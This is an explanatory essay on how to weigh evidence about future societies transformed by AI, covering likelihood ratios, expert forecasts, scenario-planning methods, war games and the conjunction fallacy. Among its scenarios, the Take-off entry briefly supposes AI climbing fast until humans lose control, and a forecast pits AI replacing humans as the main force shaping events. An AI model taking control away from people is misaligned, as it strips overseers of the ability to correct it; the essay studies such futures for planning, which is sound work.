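# What counts as evidence about societies transformed by AI

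## The problem of evidence about a society nobody has seen

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No society has yet been transformed by AI in this way, so nobody can observe the effects on work, politics or human control of events. People still argue about these effects, often confidently, using imagined scenarios, the frequency of comparable events in the past, historical analogies, long records of economic growth, studies of present-day societies, and expert forecasts. They disagree about how far this evidence applies to a very different future, and that disagreement underlies many disputes about AI.

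Take a single question. Ten years after AI becomes able to do most office jobs, will most people still have paid work?

A scenario writer answers by describing a sequence of events. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* outlines one. The joint essay, published in November 2025, was written by the team behind a detailed scenario about superhuman AI and by two critics who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. In its outline, while AI can do only some tasks, people who lose one task move to another, and employment holds up. Then a company builds AI that learns new work as well as the best humans do, faster and more cheaply. Moving to another task no longer helps people, because the AI is better at that too. In this scenario, the answer is no if such AI arrives early in the ten years, and yes if it arrives late or never.

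Historians looking for a precedent usually choose electricity. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites research finding that productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades. Ten years is early on that timescale, and most people still have jobs.

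*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked some sixty economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpassed humans in most cognitive and physical tasks, including all the work of paralegals and clerks. The median economist then expected the share of American adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from about 62% to 59.3% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. These figures suggest that a majority would still be working or looking for work in 2040, though a smaller one than today. But the pooled forecasts gave roughly a one in seven chance that the share would be below 45% by 2050.

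There is no obvious way to combine these answers. One is a story with no probability attached, one is a precedent, and one is a median of opinions that also rely on precedents. To compare them, it helps to ask what would make a fact count for one answer and against another.

### What makes a fact count

A fact favours one hypothesis over a rival if it was more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio measures by how much: it is the probability of the fact if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule then says how far to move:

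odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose businesses have so far adopted AI slowly. To use invented numbers, let the probability of slow adoption be 0.9 if change takes decades and 0.6 if change comes late and fast, since the second hypothesis also predicts a quiet start, though less firmly. The evidence then multiplies the odds in favor of "decades" by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Someone who began at even odds should move to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. Someone who began at 20% should move to about 27%, and someone at 90% to about 93%, so the three still disagree widely after seeing the same evidence.

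Fast adoption would have been stronger evidence. Slow adoption had a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.6 under the other, so fast adoption had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4. That ratio of 1 to 4 would have lowered the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to 20%. The slow start changes people's views so little because both hypotheses made it the more likely outcome. Nor can anyone multiply the odds by 1.5 again for every slow year. If adoption was slow last year, both hypotheses make it likely to be slow this year too, so the second observation has a ratio much closer to 1.

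A likelihood ratio is easy to calculate, but its inputs are hard to estimate. Karger and colleagues compare two studies of young workers that show how an input can change. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13%, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI, which looks like displacement. Humlum and Vestergaard then found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If young workers lose ground in firms that don't use the technology, the fall was fairly probable without it, and the likelihood ratio is smaller than it seemed.

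If a fact is equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1 and the fact doesn't favour either one, however striking it is. This happens more often than one would think. The Asterisk essay reports that some of its authors spent two days at a workshop in July 2025 looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, and found none. Both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would outscore human experts on all the main benchmarks then in use. Neither would have been much surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight. People often cite record scores and failed bookings in public arguments about AI, but these give almost no reason to favour one camp's view over the other's.

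An event that both sides think unlikely can still be strong evidence. If its probability is 0.10 on one view and 0.02 on the other, the likelihood ratio is 5. It therefore makes sense to look for such events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes eight weeks of work by 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical. At the end, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to bring the two groups' views together. One of the best would, on average, close about 5% of the gap. Questions about near-term economic effects, a large part of the public debate, would do little to close it. The researchers point out that such small effects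 are likely when a disagreement is very large, because if one question could resolve it, the two sides would already disagree less.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Van der Helm (2006) observed in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility* that people who study the future often use "possible", "plausible" and "probable" interchangeably. The futurist Joseph Voros separates them, in definitions that Davies (2023) reproduces. A possible future, such as one with warp drive, might happen, perhaps thanks to knowledge nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen given how we now think the world works. A probable future is likely to happen.

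Scenario writers aim for plausibility. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) surveyed the definitions in the scenario-planning literature and found that a scenario should be possible and plausible, but need not be probable. A story in which paid work disappears within ten years can meet that standard and still have a one in a thousand chance of coming true.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) quantifies ignorance using a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of a star is 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has one. The evidence's support for a star is 1/6, because only one of the six sides certainly has one. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because only two sides are ruled out. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 represents ignorance about the three unseen sides, which a single probability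 doesn't show.

For AI the gap could be enormous. Lohn shows that a stated 25% chance of catastrophe could come from an expert who is 25% certain of catastrophe and 75% certain of safety, with no ignorance. It could equally come from one who is 0.1% certain of catastrophe, 0.3% certain of safety and 99.6% ignorant. A minister would want to know which expert gave the estimate. The die example makes the method look better than it is, because nobody can count the ways a society might turn out as they can count the sides of a die. Lohn's fractions therefore rest on judgement as much as ordinary probabilities do. But they require the expert to state how much of the estimate reflects ignorance, and the even odds in the adoption example would benefit from the same breakdown.

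### What AI can do, where it is used, how society changes

The question about paid work has a hole in the middle. It starts with what AI can do and ends with what happens to society, and it skips the stage at which somebody puts the AI to use. Sarma and colleagues keep three targets apart:

- capability: a system with a given ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it;
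- deployment: firms and other users build that ability into widely used products or ways of working;
- societal transformation: the effects show up at scale in productivity, labour markets, security or relations between states.

Computer scientists usually forecast when AI will gain a capability, and economists forecast when it will affect the economy. A researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, though they may seem to contradict each other.

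It is also uncertain how quickly the stages will follow one another. The history of electricity suggests it will take decades, but software spreads faster than dynamos did. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that a capable enough AI might help with its own deployment. Still, reorganising an insurance company around a chatbot takes much more work than signing up for one.

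Slow adoption of AI is direct evidence about deployment. It is evidence about capability only if firms would have adopted a better system quickly. Using it to predict the eventual shape of society requires a theory of how capability, deployment and social change are connected, and that theory usually comes from history.

### Two camps and their histories

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the real disagreement is about history. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and profoundly alter society, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do this. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, hold that the change is inevitable. Weak ones, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, call it likely, provided that current trends continue and superintelligence proves feasible. Weak skeptics also make long-range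 predictions but expect more gradual change. Strong skeptics think such predictions are useless or not worth the effort; the economist Daron Acemoglu deliberately limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

Fisher and Severini say that anyone in this debate has to take a position on three questions that science can't settle. Can something non-biological be intelligent, and could we tell? Over what period does prediction make sense? Will innovations outpace bottlenecks, keep up with them, or fall behind?

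The best illustration of this problem is a long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, a weak skeptic who produced much of the data that Kurzweil used. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in the data, while Modis sees the middle of an S-curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off. The early part of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so the record to date is about equally likely under either view (a likelihood ratio near 1), and each man falls back on his view of how history goes. Modis's own forecasts have a mixed record. In 2005 he cautiously projected that internet use would level off at around 72% of the population, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

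Karger and colleagues asked economists both how fast AI would progress and what would follow at each speed, so their survey can test whether the claim holds beyond the feud. Another analyst, Cunningham, had concluded in 2025 that people disagree "about the AI, not about the economics", but the survey found the reverse. In the forecasts of labour-force participation in 2050, disagreement about what a given level of AI would do made up 40% of the total variance, while disagreement about which level would arrive made up 0.2%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. In their written reasons, economists appealed to electrification, cars and personal computers, as Fisher and Severini would expect.

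The test could overstate how much economists disagree about economics, because each scenario combined office skills with robotics, and two economists who accepted the same "rapid progress" may have pictured different machines. Karger and colleagues think the effect is small, since most written reasons described similar machines. The percentages above are for economists alone. The survey also questioned other groups, including employees of AI companies, and the differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them.

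The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar pattern among people whose views were much further apart. Its worried and skeptical groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping events was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. Both groups reasoned from the past. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fate of the large mammals that humans drove extinct.

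Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of argument, since they must defend a position on all three questions, and strong transformationalists must be certain of theirs. This seems right for the most sweeping claims but is less clear for narrower ones. If a machine does the payroll, the effect on the payroll clerk is the same whether or not the machine is truly intelligent. Anyone who confidently predicts that little will change must also show that AI will follow the pace of earlier machines.

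### Enough for a belief, enough for a law

Suppose a thirty-year-old paralegal accepts the 60% probability that change will take decades and decides not to retrain. If that decision is a mistake, the paralegal suffers most of the consequences, and they don't have to justify it to anyone. A government that acts on the same probability is in a different position because the consequences of its mistakes fall on other people.

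In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base their argument on the difference between private and government use of forecasts of AI catastrophe. They don't object to companies and other private decision makers using these forecasts. A tipster can offer odds on a horse race without giving reasons, but a state that restricts the release of open AI models has to justify the loss to the people who would have used them. They argue that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and a probability based on a forecaster's intuition doesn't provide the justification the state needs.

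*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, defends probabilities as a form of accountability because they let others track who turns out to be right. This works well for questions that can be answered within a year or two, but the results of forecasts about a transformed society come too late to help. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that skill at predicting elections transfers to events without precedent.

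But many policies don't require agreement on a probability. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan while still disagreeing about how likely it is. The strength of evidence a government needs should depend on what it proposes to take from people, much as courts demand more proof for a prison sentence than for damages. Plausibility is reason enough to collect better figures on AI use in firms, or to draft a plan for mass unemployment and keep it in reserve. To justify a ban on automating office work, a government would need to let the firms and workers who would lose from it examine the evidence for themselves, including where the 0.9 and the 0.6 came from.

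## How scenario planning works

Scenario planning means building several contrasting scenarios and testing plans against all of them, usually without assigning a probability to any. A government that drafts a plan for mass unemployment and keeps it in reserve has taken a first step. The method developed in nuclear strategy and then in the oil business, where the past was a poor guide to what planners feared.

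### From nuclear war to the oil shock

*Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (Wright, Cairns and colleagues, 2019) traces the method to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1950s. There had been no nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers to study, so the RAND strategist Herman Kahn wrote out, step by step, how one might begin and what might follow. In 1967 he and Anthony Wiener did something similar for whole societies in a book about the year 2000.

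Pierre Wack brought the approach to the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the early 1970s, most of Shell's managers expected oil supply to keep growing with demand, at a fairly steady price. Wack's team looked at the market from the producing countries' side. Some of these countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground, and if they did, the price would jump. The team warned managers of this possibility before October 1973, when war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers cut output and the price roughly quadrupled within months. The team had understood the producers' motives but had not predicted the war, the embargo or the timing. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 1985, Wack judged that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres had really acted on the insights from the scenarios.

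*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits Shell with coping much better than its competitors, and the case made scenario planning popular in business. The case is thin evidence for the method, since people retell it because it ended well, and Wright and colleagues point out that practitioners seldom write up their failures. *Polyscene* (2026) reports that research is mixed on whether scenario planning reduces bias.

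### From a question to four stories

The best-known version of the method builds four stories from two uncertainties. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide from the UK Government Office for Science, explains to officials how to use it. In an invented example, the governors of a regional college that trains bookkeepers and payroll clerks must decide whether to put up a new building for the course.

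The planners start by agreeing on a question: "What office skills will local employers pay for in 2040?" Asking "How many bookkeepers will they need?" would assume that bookkeeping will still be a job, and "What is the future of work?" would be too broad to be useful.

Next they list driving forces, the outside changes that could affect the answer. They use a checklist (politics, economics, society, technology, law, environment) to avoid listing only technology. The forces they identify are the number of school leavers, state funding for retraining, the price of electricity, whether AI can keep a firm's books for a year without anyone checking, and whether the law requires a qualified person to sign the accounts.

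Then they rank the forces by importance and uncertainty. The people who will leave school in 2040 have already been born, so their number is important but fairly certain, and it goes into every story. The price of electricity is uncertain but matters little to a college. The last two forces on the list are both important and uncertain, so they become the axes. GO-Science's *Scenarios* (2024), a worksheet for running the workshop, allows about an hour for this step and has participants vote on the axes. The axes therefore reflect what about a dozen participants thought mattered most.

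The axes should also be independent of each other, and these two may not be. If AI keeps faultless books for years, legislators have less reason to insist on a signature. The governors go ahead anyway and get four stories:

- Red Pen: AI makes mistakes and the law requires a signature. Firms employ fewer clerks, who spend their days correcting the AI's entries.
- Rubber Stamp: AI keeps the books unaided, but a qualified person must sign. A handful of licensed signatories serve the whole region.
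- Correction Fluid: AI makes mistakes and nobody has to sign. Small firms do without a bookkeeper until the tax office finds an error, then pay somebody to sort it out.
- Out Tray: AI keeps the books unaided and nobody has to sign. Bookkeeping stops being an occupation.

A real exercise would describe how each world came about and what it was like to live in. The governors would then try out their options in each story and judge whether each option still works, needs changing or becomes pointless.

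| Option | Red Pen | Rubber Stamp | Correction Fluid | Out Tray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put up a building for the two-year course | Change | Pointless | Change | Pointless |
| Start a short course in checking AI-kept accounts | Holds up | Change | Holds up | Pointless |
| Rent classrooms by the year | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up | Holds up |

Renting holds up in every scenario, and the governors can see that without estimating any probabilities. But suppose that building would save £1 million compared with renting if demand for the course survives, and lose £3 million if it doesn't. Building is the better bet only if the chance of survival is above 75%. When flexibility costs money, the governors need at least a rough idea of how likely the scenarios are, or a rule for deciding without one. Robust decision making tries to supply such a rule.

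The last step is to choose signposts, observations that would show which scenario is coming true. Sarma and colleagues want these to be concrete and tied to a reassessment of plans. For example, if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, planners who had assumed slow progress should reconsider their plans. A useful signpost has a high likelihood ratio. Suppose insurers are six times as likely to offer discounts to firms with AI-kept books in the two worlds where the AI is reliable as in the two where it isn't. A discount would then give the governors considerable evidence that the AI is reliable.

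FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a practitioners' guide, warns that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. The college example does this, since every story still has small firms, a tax office and a college with governors, which a society transformed by AI might not have.

### Exploring, predicting and working backwards

The college's stories are exploratory, meaning they cover a range of things that could happen. A predictive scenario describes what its writers expect, or something close to it. *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI, is predictive, and its writers call it a forecast. Backcasting starts from a future that people want and works back to the steps that could lead there.

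Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) set out five exploratory scenarios in *Advanced AI*, written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They considered two axes too few, so they listed 25 factors, kept nine that seemed fairly independent and relevant to policy, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question was whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful models.

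Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded those that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They thought an arms race unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research, for instance, and that rule alone removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128. They grouped what was left into about ten narratives and revised them with comments from 20 outside experts. This produced five scenarios with two endings each:

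- Plateau: progress stalls. Either cheap, modest tools spread widely, or criminals use freely available models in a wave of cyberattacks.
- Big AI: a few companies dominate with capable AI agents. Either digital workers drive growth at the expense of labour, or the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.
- Diplomacy: a serious AI incident slows development. Either licensed progress continues cautiously, or a pause starts to give way under competition.
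- Arms Race: the United States and China compete through state-backed projects. Either they go to war, or they settle into a long standoff.
- Take-off: AI automates AI research and its abilities climb very fast. Either humans lose control, or developers in many countries share the lead.

The number of scenarios that end badly doesn't show how likely AI is to go wrong, because the scenarios aren't a representative sample of possible futures. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, says it left out futures in which powerful open models circulate without large-scale misuse. It didn't consider them unlikely, but thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers, which is a sensible reason to choose a scenario for a planning exercise.

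The team also considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it. Yet the web version of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* lists among its main lessons that futures without disruption are "unlikely". That may well be true, but it is a judgement of probability that the method didn't produce. Leaving out probabilities also makes the scenarios hard to score. In Plateau, progress has flattened by late 2026. In reality it hadn't, but because the team never said how likely Plateau was, this can't be counted as a forecasting error.

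In June 2024, RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present-day decisions, brought 12 people together in Washington to try backcasting. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes the day. The participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers gave them two pleasant versions of 2045. In "Rising Choir", AI supports local production and direct democracy at every level of society. In "The Singularis", people who have augmented themselves with AI live in harmony with people who haven't. The participants had to imagine that they already lived there and explain how it had happened, including the key actions between 2025 and 2030 and which surprises had helped or got in the way.

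The organisers worried that such worlds would be too strange to reason about, so they added three historical case studies, on machines that displaced workers, on electricity and productivity, and on the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The case studies were meant to restrain the imagination by showing how earlier changes went, and to loosen it by showing how different the past was from the present. The discussion turned to monopoly in the AI industry, more flexible regulation and international cooperation.

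Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but they had no comparison group that worked without it. They recommend designing later workshops to measure the benefit, and they would also let participants write their own futures next time. A successful backcast can show that a route to the desired future exists and which early steps lie on the routes to several futures, but it doesn't show how likely the desired future is.

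### Letting other people make the moves

A role-play exercise divides a scenario's decisions among different people, whereas a single writer has everyone do what the writer finds natural. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, four teams typically play two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team picks two policy actions of any kind and divides its research effort among technologies. The two-action limit forces players to neglect some problems, as real leaders must. Teams commit to their moves before seeing the others', and they can keep some of their own secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using each team's budget and its scores for soft, hard and cyber power.

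Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Some patterns recurred. Players stole AI models and research secrets. Companies assured governments that they cared about safety but gave it low priority internally. Blocs formed along national lines, and a bloc that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate.

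The 43 games are limited evidence about the future. Their rules set up a race, so the racing was partly built in. The study consists of the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, decided the outcomes of moves and wrote the paper. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the games. Most players knew more about AI than the general public, and many worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They also say that running the games made them much more worried about war over AI, but this is hard to interpret because the games were their own.

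Role-play is good at bringing up moves that a planner had not thought of. If many players find a way to cheat on an agreement, anyone drafting a real one should look at how they did it. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) argues that the field had made too little use of realistic role-play, but warns that the quality of role-play depends heavily on the facilitator and the participants' expertise.

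### The climate dispute over probabilities

Scenario planners disagree about whether to consider probability. Wright and colleagues describe three schools. A French school, La Prospective, and an American one, Probabilistic Modified Trends, try to identify the most probable scenarios. The school that grew out of Shell's work, Intuitive Logics, explores the limits of what is possible and leaves probability out.

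Climate researchers argued publicly about whether to say how likely each scenario was. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. They fell into four families, based on whether development was global or regional and whether priorities were economic or environmental. The panel declined to say that any scenario was more likely than another. Its 2001 assessment combined the scenarios with climate models and projected between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by 2100.

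In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (*Nature*, 2001), the Stanford climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that policymakers have to weigh how likely a danger is as well as how bad, and that they will make up their own probabilities if experts don't provide them. The IPCC's range of 1.4 to 5.8°C doesn't show which values are more likely. Someone who treats every value in the range as equally likely gets a 30% chance of more than 4.5°C, while someone who assumes that the middle is most likely, with the odds falling steadily to zero at both ends, gets 17%.

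Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that scientists can estimate probabilities for natural systems from measurements and repeated trials, but that future emissions depend on what people decide to do. Assigning a probability to a whole course of social development would, in their view, present an expert's opinion as science and hide the uncertainty it was meant to measure.

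Later events bore out Schneider's warning about users. In 2011 climate modellers adopted a new set of pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100. Many researchers and journalists came to call it "business as usual", as though the world were heading there. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that it required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, and that policies then in force would lead to about 3°C of warming. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended the pathway in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*, because total emissions since 2005 had stayed very close to it. This is a reasonable case for using RCP8.5 in studies of the next few decades, but it does little to justify calling it "business as usual" through 2100, because most of the extra coal would be burned later in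 the century.

Grübler and Nakićenović were still right that the probability of high emissions depends on policy. Forecasters can account for this by giving conditional probabilities, such as how likely a given amount of warming is if current policies continue and how likely it is if governments adopt a carbon tax. Sarma and colleagues recommend the same for AI. An official can't tell from a bare 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would raise or lower it. Conditional estimates are still partly opinion, but they are more useful than giving no probabilities, because readers of AI scenarios may then make up their own, as readers of climate scenarios did.

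### Testing a proposal with a story

A scenario can be useful even if nobody believes it will happen. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which Joshua Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo published in October 2025, asks anyone with a proposal for managing advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer must keep asking what happens next and whether each government and company is acting in its own interests, and the story should explain why if one isn't. One reader objected that heads of government often act from pride or whim. That is true, but a writer can include such behavior in the story.

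One proposal is to retrain workers who lose their jobs to AI, as governments have done with displaced workers before. Anyone writing a scenario in which AI can do all office work has to specify where these workers go. They might move to manual jobs, but then the writer has to consider whether there are enough of those jobs and how long it will be until automated researchers solve robotics. The proposal may still hold up, but its supporters have to explain what workers would be retrained to do.

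Turner and Kokotajlo caught a mistake of their own this way. They wanted a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, but realised that neither country could check on the other because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which changed what they wanted governments to do first.

Turner and Kokotajlo don't think passing the test is enough to justify a policy. They compare the test to asking a construction firm for a blueprint and a budget, since a firm that supplies both may still not deserve the contract. Failing doesn't always rule a policy out. For example, they argue that making AI developers legally liable for harm would do little in a scenario where a company doubts that its best system is safe and has a Chinese competitor two months behind. A supporter of liability can reply that this scenario is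 unlikely, or that liability addresses a different danger. Turner and Kokotajlo accept such replies, but then ask how likely the supporter's own scenario is and how much it had to be distorted to make the policy matter, which the scenario alone can't show.

A capable writer could produce a convincing story about mass unemployment whether or not it was coming, so the story's existence is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). But a story can bring to light a fact or causal link that does change an estimate, such as the lack of technology for verifying a pause in AI development, and people can examine that fact or link without the story. A story can also refute a claim that something always works, since one plausible exception is enough. If competent people try hard to write a plausible path to an outcome and fail, their failure is modest evidence against that outcome.

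Turner and Kokotajlo list the risks of their method. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles. It also doesn't show how sure its writers are of each detail, because readers don't want to be told that the United States nationalises an AI company "with 38% probability". Writers can also fixate on a single story, or come to think it more likely because they have imagined it in detail.

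Kokotajlo and his colleagues later published *AI 2040: Plan A*, the policy scenario that the essay had promised, which describes a way to delay superintelligence. By the time Kokotajlo discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan.

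## What experiments show about scenarios and judgement

Turner and Kokotajlo worry that people who imagine a scenario in detail will come to think it more likely. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1970s. Most of their experiments can show that a story changed people's beliefs, but few can show whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

In one of the simplest experiments, described in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain why their candidate had won made no further difference, so the effect seems to come from picturing the event, not from finding reasons for it. In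 a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but not that it would have a better record.

Carter won, so the students who had imagined his victory were closer to the truth. This was luck, because Carroll had chosen what they would imagine.

### Why added detail convinces people

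Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. People who judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts commit the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with a character called Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second answer.

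The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. To make that reading less likely, Tversky and Kahneman asked another 119 people to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer statement higher.

The same paper tests predictions about world events. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's average was more than three times as high. Two similar questions, one of them put to 245 students, gave the same pattern:

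| Event in 1983 | Average estimate | Cause added | Average estimate with the cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A North American flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened than how likely both are to happen. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second. Another of their experiments supports this. They asked students whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age in the second option was that of an unrelated man, only 29% made the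 mistake.

Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a danger that the first had overlooked. In that case, the first group's 0.14% was too low, and the scenario improved the estimate. Neither event happened in 1983, but this doesn't settle which estimate was better, since both groups thought the events very unlikely. A reminder can't explain the answers about Linda, though, because those students saw both statements.

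The wording of a question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many men out of 100, the error rate fell to 25%, and to 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many supposed biases disappear when questions use frequencies.

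A reader of an AI scenario could use the same method by imagining 100 possible futures and estimating in how many AI does most office work by 2040, and in how many it does so after a breakthrough at one particular company in 2028. Both counts would be guesses, but the second can't be larger than the first, and this is easier to see with counts than with probabilities.

### Ten steps at 80%

Suppose a story about the end of paid office work has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable could easily find the whole story believable too. In the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

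The 11% is the probability that the story happens exactly as written. If the story has an insurer in Ohio close its claims department in March 2029, the writer probably isn't predicting that exact place or month. The story stands for a family of similar ones. If only four of the ten steps are needed for office work to end, and the other six are there to make the story vivid, the relevant probability is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

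There may also be other routes to the same outcome. If there are five independent routes, each with a 10.7% chance, the probability of at least one occurring is 1 − (1 − 0.107)⁵, or about 43%. The total is lower if the routes share a step, such as the invention of the AI itself. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people who judge probability by imagining scenarios tend to rate an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps above an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. A careful plan, for example, succeeds through a chain of likely steps but can fail in many unlikely ways. This is a reason to doubt reassuring stories as well as frightening ones, because a story in which a company keeps control of its AI when every safeguard works is also a chain of likely steps.

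Multiplication can also give too low an answer if the steps depend on a common cause and someone estimates each step separately. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress stays fast. If it does, each of the ten steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if it doesn't, each has a 35% chance. Taken alone, each step still has an 80% chance:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80

But the probability of all ten is much higher than 11%:

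0.75 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.25 × 0.35¹⁰ ≈ 0.45

The steps in this scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so a skeptic who multiplies ten separate estimates would understate its probability by a factor of four. But writers who say their scenario represents a family of similar scenarios should name the steps that all of them share. Otherwise they could claim almost any outcome as a success.

### When experts unpacked a country's future

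In some scenario exercises, people divide a broad possibility into more specific ones instead of reading a story. Psychologists call this unpacking. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent almost 20 years scoring experts' political predictions, tried it on the question of whether Canada would break up.

Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when the experts considered the basic question, their probabilities added up to 100%, as they should. When Tetlock then had them consider separate combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, their probabilities added up to 158% on average. The total was highest, at 209%, among "foxes", Tetlock's name for experts who combine many ideas, as opposed to "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything. According to Econlib (2006), foxes who specialised in the subject were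 the worst affected, perhaps because they could picture each path most vividly.

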